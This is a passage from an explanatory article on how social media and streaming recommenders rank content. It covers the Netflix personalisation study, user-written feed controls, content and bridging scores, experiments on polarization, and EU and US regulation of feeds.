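The remaining difficulty is how long the effects take to appear. After one month, Facebook's users seemed more active without the quality scores, and the company needed two years to learn that they were less active. Most of these experiments would not detect harm that builds up more slowly, such as worse sleep or a gradually distorted picture of the news, and none would detect it if it never made anyone leave.

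### What the Netflix study measured

Netflix should be a favourable case, since its customers pay for a subscription they can cancel. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much Netflix's recommender adds to viewing. All but one of the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor.

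They used 35 days of data from early 2025 on about 2 million American users and some 7,000 films and series. In their model, each user chooses one title a day, or none, according to a score:

score = match with the user's tastes + bonus if recommended + chance

The recommender shows titles to people who are already likely to watch them, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect. To estimate the bonus, the researchers compared users and situations that were alike in the data the recommender uses but received different recommendations. These differences arose largely because Netflix includes some recommendations at random to learn from them. The researchers then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users, in which Netflix made some categories more prominent. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation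 of 0.86 with the actual switches.

The researchers used the model to simulate replacing the current recommender. Engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 4 percent with the kind of method Netflix used a decade earlier, by 12 percent with the most popular titles recommended to everyone, and by 16 percent with random recommendations. Moderately popular titles gained most from good targeting. This is fairly strong evidence that personalisation leads people to watch things they would otherwise have missed.

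It is much weaker evidence of how much they benefit, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about consumer welfare. The bonus captures any reason a recommendation makes people more likely to choose a title. It would be the same size whether a viewer discovered a film she loved through the recommendation or chose one she didn't love because of a misleading picture. The model also treats not watching as a single option, whether the viewer would otherwise have been bored or gone to bed early.

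The 16 percent fall in viewing could overstate the loss of benefit if people mainly gave up programmes they barely cared about, or understate it if they kept watching as often but chose worse. The researchers cite earlier findings that engagement and variety correlate with retention, but their own data cover five weeks of viewing and don't show who cancelled. Netflix could estimate the recommender's value to customers by randomly assigning some of them to a simpler version for a year, then comparing how many cancelled and finding out how much the rest would pay to switch back.

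## Ranking by users' instructions or by the content itself

Clicks, survey answers and return visits can only come from people who have already seen an item. With language models, platforms can also rank posts by users' own descriptions of the feed they want, or by a model's assessment of a new post's qualities before anyone has reacted to it. Either could replace predicted engagement, but the largest platforms have mostly used them to adjust feeds that still depend on it.

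### Asking for a different feed

Instagram has let users make written requests more widely than most platforms. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes its Your Algorithm feature, which shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. The feature launched in the United States in December 2025 and covered only Reels, the app's short videos. Since June 2026 the same settings have applied to the main feed, Reels and Explore page worldwide, but only in English. Instagram adds a label such as "From Running" to posts it recommends because of a listed interest.

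Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets users request changes to their feeds in public posts. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user writes a post beginning "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of. The feed then changes for three days, and anyone who reposts the request gets the same change. The feature launched in February 2026 in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom. Three days suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series, but someone who always wants less celebrity gossip would have to repeat the public request every three days.

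YouTube puts recommendations based on written requests in a separate feed from its ordinary ones. According to Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026), it began offering this custom feed to American users in May 2026. YouTube's example is a request for guided meditations under 10 minutes to help the user unwind after work. Users can have one custom feed at a time, and a prompt expires after 30 days without use. Videos watched there go into the user's watch history, so they may influence the ordinary Home feed. YouTube calls the feature experimental and is monitoring its effect on views, watch time and revenue.

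X has mostly offered fixed topics. MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 X gave paying subscribers on iPhones custom timelines on more than 75 topics and a tool for snoozing topics such as politics or sport. In June its head of product, Nikita Bier, showed a prototype in which a user types a request and Grok turns it into sliders for topics such as science and gaming. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) lists the problems Bier said X had not solved. He doubted that people could express their preferences through such controls, or that X could reliably turn those preferences into a timeline. He also asked whether X should show news of an earthquake or a terrorist attack to someone who has opted out of news.

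Most of these controls let users choose topics, which doesn't separate clickbait from other items on the same topic. If headlines A and B from the earlier example are about the same subject, a request for more of that subject raises both equally, and A still gets more clicks. None of the companies says that it stops using predicted engagement to choose among the items that match a request. YouTube's prompts also let users ask for a mood or a length, but they don't change the Home feed.

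Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so its feeds can rely much less on engagement. In March 2026 the company's former chief executive presented Attie, an app that builds a feed from a conversation with an AI assistant. The Indian Express' *Bluesky introduces Attie* (2026) describes it as a separate product, open at first only to people who had attended a conference. By July Attie also had a research mode for studying trends and communities on the network, according to Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026).

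### Scoring what a post says

MySky, a feed that independent researchers run on Bluesky, gives each post two scores. One is the usual prediction of whether the user will like, share or comment on it. The other rates how constructive the post is, judged by qualities such as reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity and respect. The two scores have equal weight by default, according to Jonathan Stray's *MySky* (AT Protocol, September 2026), but users can change the weights and the mix of sources the feed draws posts from.

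The earlier example of the dog owners shows how the weights affect the ranking. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that the post insulting people who let their dogs off the lead gets 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for constructiveness. A farmer's post about losing sheep to loose dogs, which asks owners what would persuade them to use a lead, gets 0.5 for engagement and 0.8 for constructiveness. With equal weights, the farmer's post ranks first, by 0.65 to 0.50. If the weights add up to 1, the insulting post returns to the top once engagement's weight exceeds about 0.64.

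MySky still uses predicted engagement, but in a smaller role that users can reduce. Its developers plan to add a language model that scores how well a post matches a user's written description of an ideal feed. Users could then ask for qualities that no topic list contains, such as headlines that give the answer.

In X's published code, the ranking model predicts likes, replies and other actions from a user's past engagement, and a post's final score is a weighted sum of those predictions (X, 2026). The model, which the company calls "Grok-based", borrows its design from an early version of Grok. A separate system, Grox, examines the content of posts to detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce X's rules.

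Mehmet Aras, a programmer, found that Grox can also give posts a quality score and a "slop score", and rate replies from 0 to 3. But in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, he adds that the release omits the instructions Grox receives, and that the code doesn't show how the live feed uses the results. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also calls Grok's role in the ranking unclear. Mick interprets a later release as showing that a post labelled as insulting never reaches the main feed of anyone who doesn't follow its author. If he is right, X keeps such posts out of those feeds because of their content, however much engagement it predicts for them.

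X's announced changes still focus on predicting behaviour. In October 2026 Elon Musk described a new ranking model that better estimates how long someone will spend on a post, and a new model that gathers candidate posts by looking for ones people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that an argument or a deliberately suspenseful story can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can.

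### Moving hostile posts on X

Researchers have tested content scores on X without the company's help. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) provided the method. It adapted social scientists' survey measures of antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for breaking democratic rules to help one's own party, so that a language model could rate how strongly a post expresses each attitude. The feed could then move the highest-scoring posts down.

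Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, then tried this on real feeds. They recruited 1,256 Americans who agreed to let a browser extension alter what X showed them for 10 days during the 2024 election campaign. The steps were:

1. X's own algorithm chose the posts for the participant's feed.
2. Before the posts appeared, a language model identified those expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party.
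3. Depending on the participant's random assignment, the extension changed the order so that the person saw fewer or more of these posts.
4. The participant rated their feelings towards the other party.

The researchers had registered the design in advance. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Seeing more hostile posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away. According to The Decoder, the researchers compare the shift to the change in polarization that usually occurs in the United States over three years. Two points sounds like a lot in that comparison partly because national averages move slowly.

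The result is still notable, because switching people's Facebook and Instagram feeds to chronological order for three months had not measurably changed their hostility to the other party. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the good and bad effects may have cancelled out. The extension on X changed the amount of one kind of post and left most of the feed unchanged.

Ten days is too short to show whether the warmer feelings last. Changing 1,256 feeds also gave writers no reason to write differently. The experiment measured hostility between parties, which matters to society but isn't the same as user welfare, since someone can enjoy attacks on the other party and be annoyed to lose them.

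### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same technique on a larger scale. Its organisers offered $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms, and a panel of experts judged the finalists. According to the challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, five winners were then tested in an experiment from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension could reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, X and Reddit.

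The organisers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to a control group, and each algorithm changed a person's feeds on all three platforms at once. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the new rankings lowered the preregistered index of polarization. In his account of MySky, Stray says the feeds that lowered affective polarization were designed to help people communicate across differences.

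This experiment lasted six months, compared with ten days for the X experiment, and an effect across three platforms is less likely to come from a quirk of X. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so anyone who also used these platforms on a phone still saw the ordinary feed there. This probably made the measured effects smaller than they would have been if the feed had changed on every device. As in the X experiment, the people who write posts had no reason to adapt to the new ranking.

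The title's claim about engagement also needs qualifying, because the extension started with feeds that Facebook, X and Reddit had already filled using their own rankings. The experiment therefore supports adding a content score to an engagement-based system, but it doesn't show that a platform could drop predicted engagement and keep its users. The long tests of chronological feeds suggest that users would spend less time on the platform.

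### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X doesn't simply count the ratings. It fits a model in which:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

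The system looks for the values that best reproduce the table of who rated which notes, without being told anyone's politics. If one set of people keeps approving notes that another set rejects, the model gives the two sets viewpoints with opposite signs. It then attributes as much of a note's approval as it can to shared viewpoint and treats the rest as the note's helpfulness. X shows a note on the post only if its helpfulness passes a threshold.

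Suppose that 100 people, 80 who lean left and 20 who lean right, rate two notes. In this simplified version, everyone is equally lenient and the helpfulness score includes the overall average.

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Total approvals | Slant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 95% | 5% | 77 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| Note Q | 65% | 65% | 65 | 0 | 0.65 |

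With viewpoints of −1 for the left and +1 for the right, the formula gives Note P a predicted rating of 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 from the left and 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 from the right, which matches the table. A majority vote would choose P, but the bridging model ranks Q higher. Adding more left-leaning raters would increase P's total but not its helpfulness.

A feed could apply the same calculation to likes. Facebook found that comments with reactions from across the political spectrum tended to be better, which suggests that this could work. The provocative post about dogs would get little credit for likes from people who already dislike dog owners. But a bridging score needs reactions from both sides, so it arrives late for news and may never arrive for a post that few people see. It also rewards anything uncontroversial, such as a photograph of a kitten, so it is more useful for choosing among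 political posts than for deciding how much politics to show.

Stray also uses the word "bridging" for MySky's constructiveness score, which is based on whether the text of a post attempts to communicate across differences. MySky can therefore score a post as soon as it is published, but the score doesn't measure whether people on the other side approved of it.

### Defaults, imitation and the choice of values

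A control can help only the people who use it, which on most platforms is a few percent of users. Social Media Today expects most Instagram users to ignore Your Algorithm too, and points out that Instagram has little reason to mind, because its own recommendations have been increasing use of Reels. MySky has more than 60,000 daily users, some of whom may never move a slider. Bluesky has over 40 million users in total, though many may rarely open the app.

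The default therefore decides what most people see. Stray and DiResta (2026) make this point about the large platforms in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, but it applies just as much to the equal weights in MySky, which they built. Written requests also share a weakness with other stated preferences. When Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline of tweets that people said they wanted, it was calmer largely because it left out the other side.

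Creators can write for a content score just as they write headlines for clicks. If describing personal experience raises a post's score, people have a reason to invent some. In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, creators benefit from gaming when it takes less effort than quality, and an author can now use a chatbot to make an unfair attack sound curious and respectful in seconds. The reranking experiments changed too few feeds to detect this kind of gaming.

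X withholds some of its models to make them harder to evade. MySky publishes its whole system, so users can check how it works, but authors can also study how to evade it. If a system is secret, a company could define "low quality" to include criticism of itself, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

Even honest designers have to choose what to score. Stray and DiResta argue that "there is no value-free algorithm", and that MySky's purpose is to let users make the choice. They are right that engagement ranking isn't neutral, since it favours whatever people react to. But many users keep the default, which MySky's designers chose for them. The same designers worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so they also have an interest in its results. It is fairly easy to agree on scoring hostility between parties, because many people on both sides say they want less of it. Agreeing on a score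 for whether a post is fair to a government or respectful of a religion would be much harder.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly regulated the use of personal data and the design of apps, leaving platforms to choose their own ranking objectives. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. A platform can obey this rule with a chronological feed, but it can also obey it and still rank by engagement, for example by showing everyone the same list of the videos that got the most clicks nationwide. MySky's personalised feed, however, would count as profiling even if a user turned engagement down to zero.

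The European Commission has also used the Act against addictive design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law, citing the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it. It goes further than the profiling rule because the Commission treats the recommender as part of what makes the app hard to stop using.

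In the United States, the pressure has come mainly from states and courts, and most of it concerns children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. New York also requires mental health warnings on platforms that use infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic ranking, according to Geo News' *Meta adjusting teen-focused policies to draw young users back to Instagram* (2025).

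In August 2026, five months after the verdict in *K.G.M.*, Meta settled a case in which states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Meta denied the allegations. It agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement in Texas.

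The settlement requires Meta to offer young users a feed without algorithmic personalisation. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that this feed will be optional, but a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. will apply to users under 18 unless a parent lifts them. If few teenagers choose the optional feed, most will spend their allowed time on a feed that Meta still decides how to rank.

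Meta must also stop displaying the number of likes on minors' posts, but this doesn't prevent it from using those likes in its ranking. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the settlement lowers the default limit to one hour and requires Meta to pay more. A company that makes its app less engaging risks losing users if its rivals don't do the same, and making the stricter terms depend on the rivals' agreement reduces that risk for Meta.
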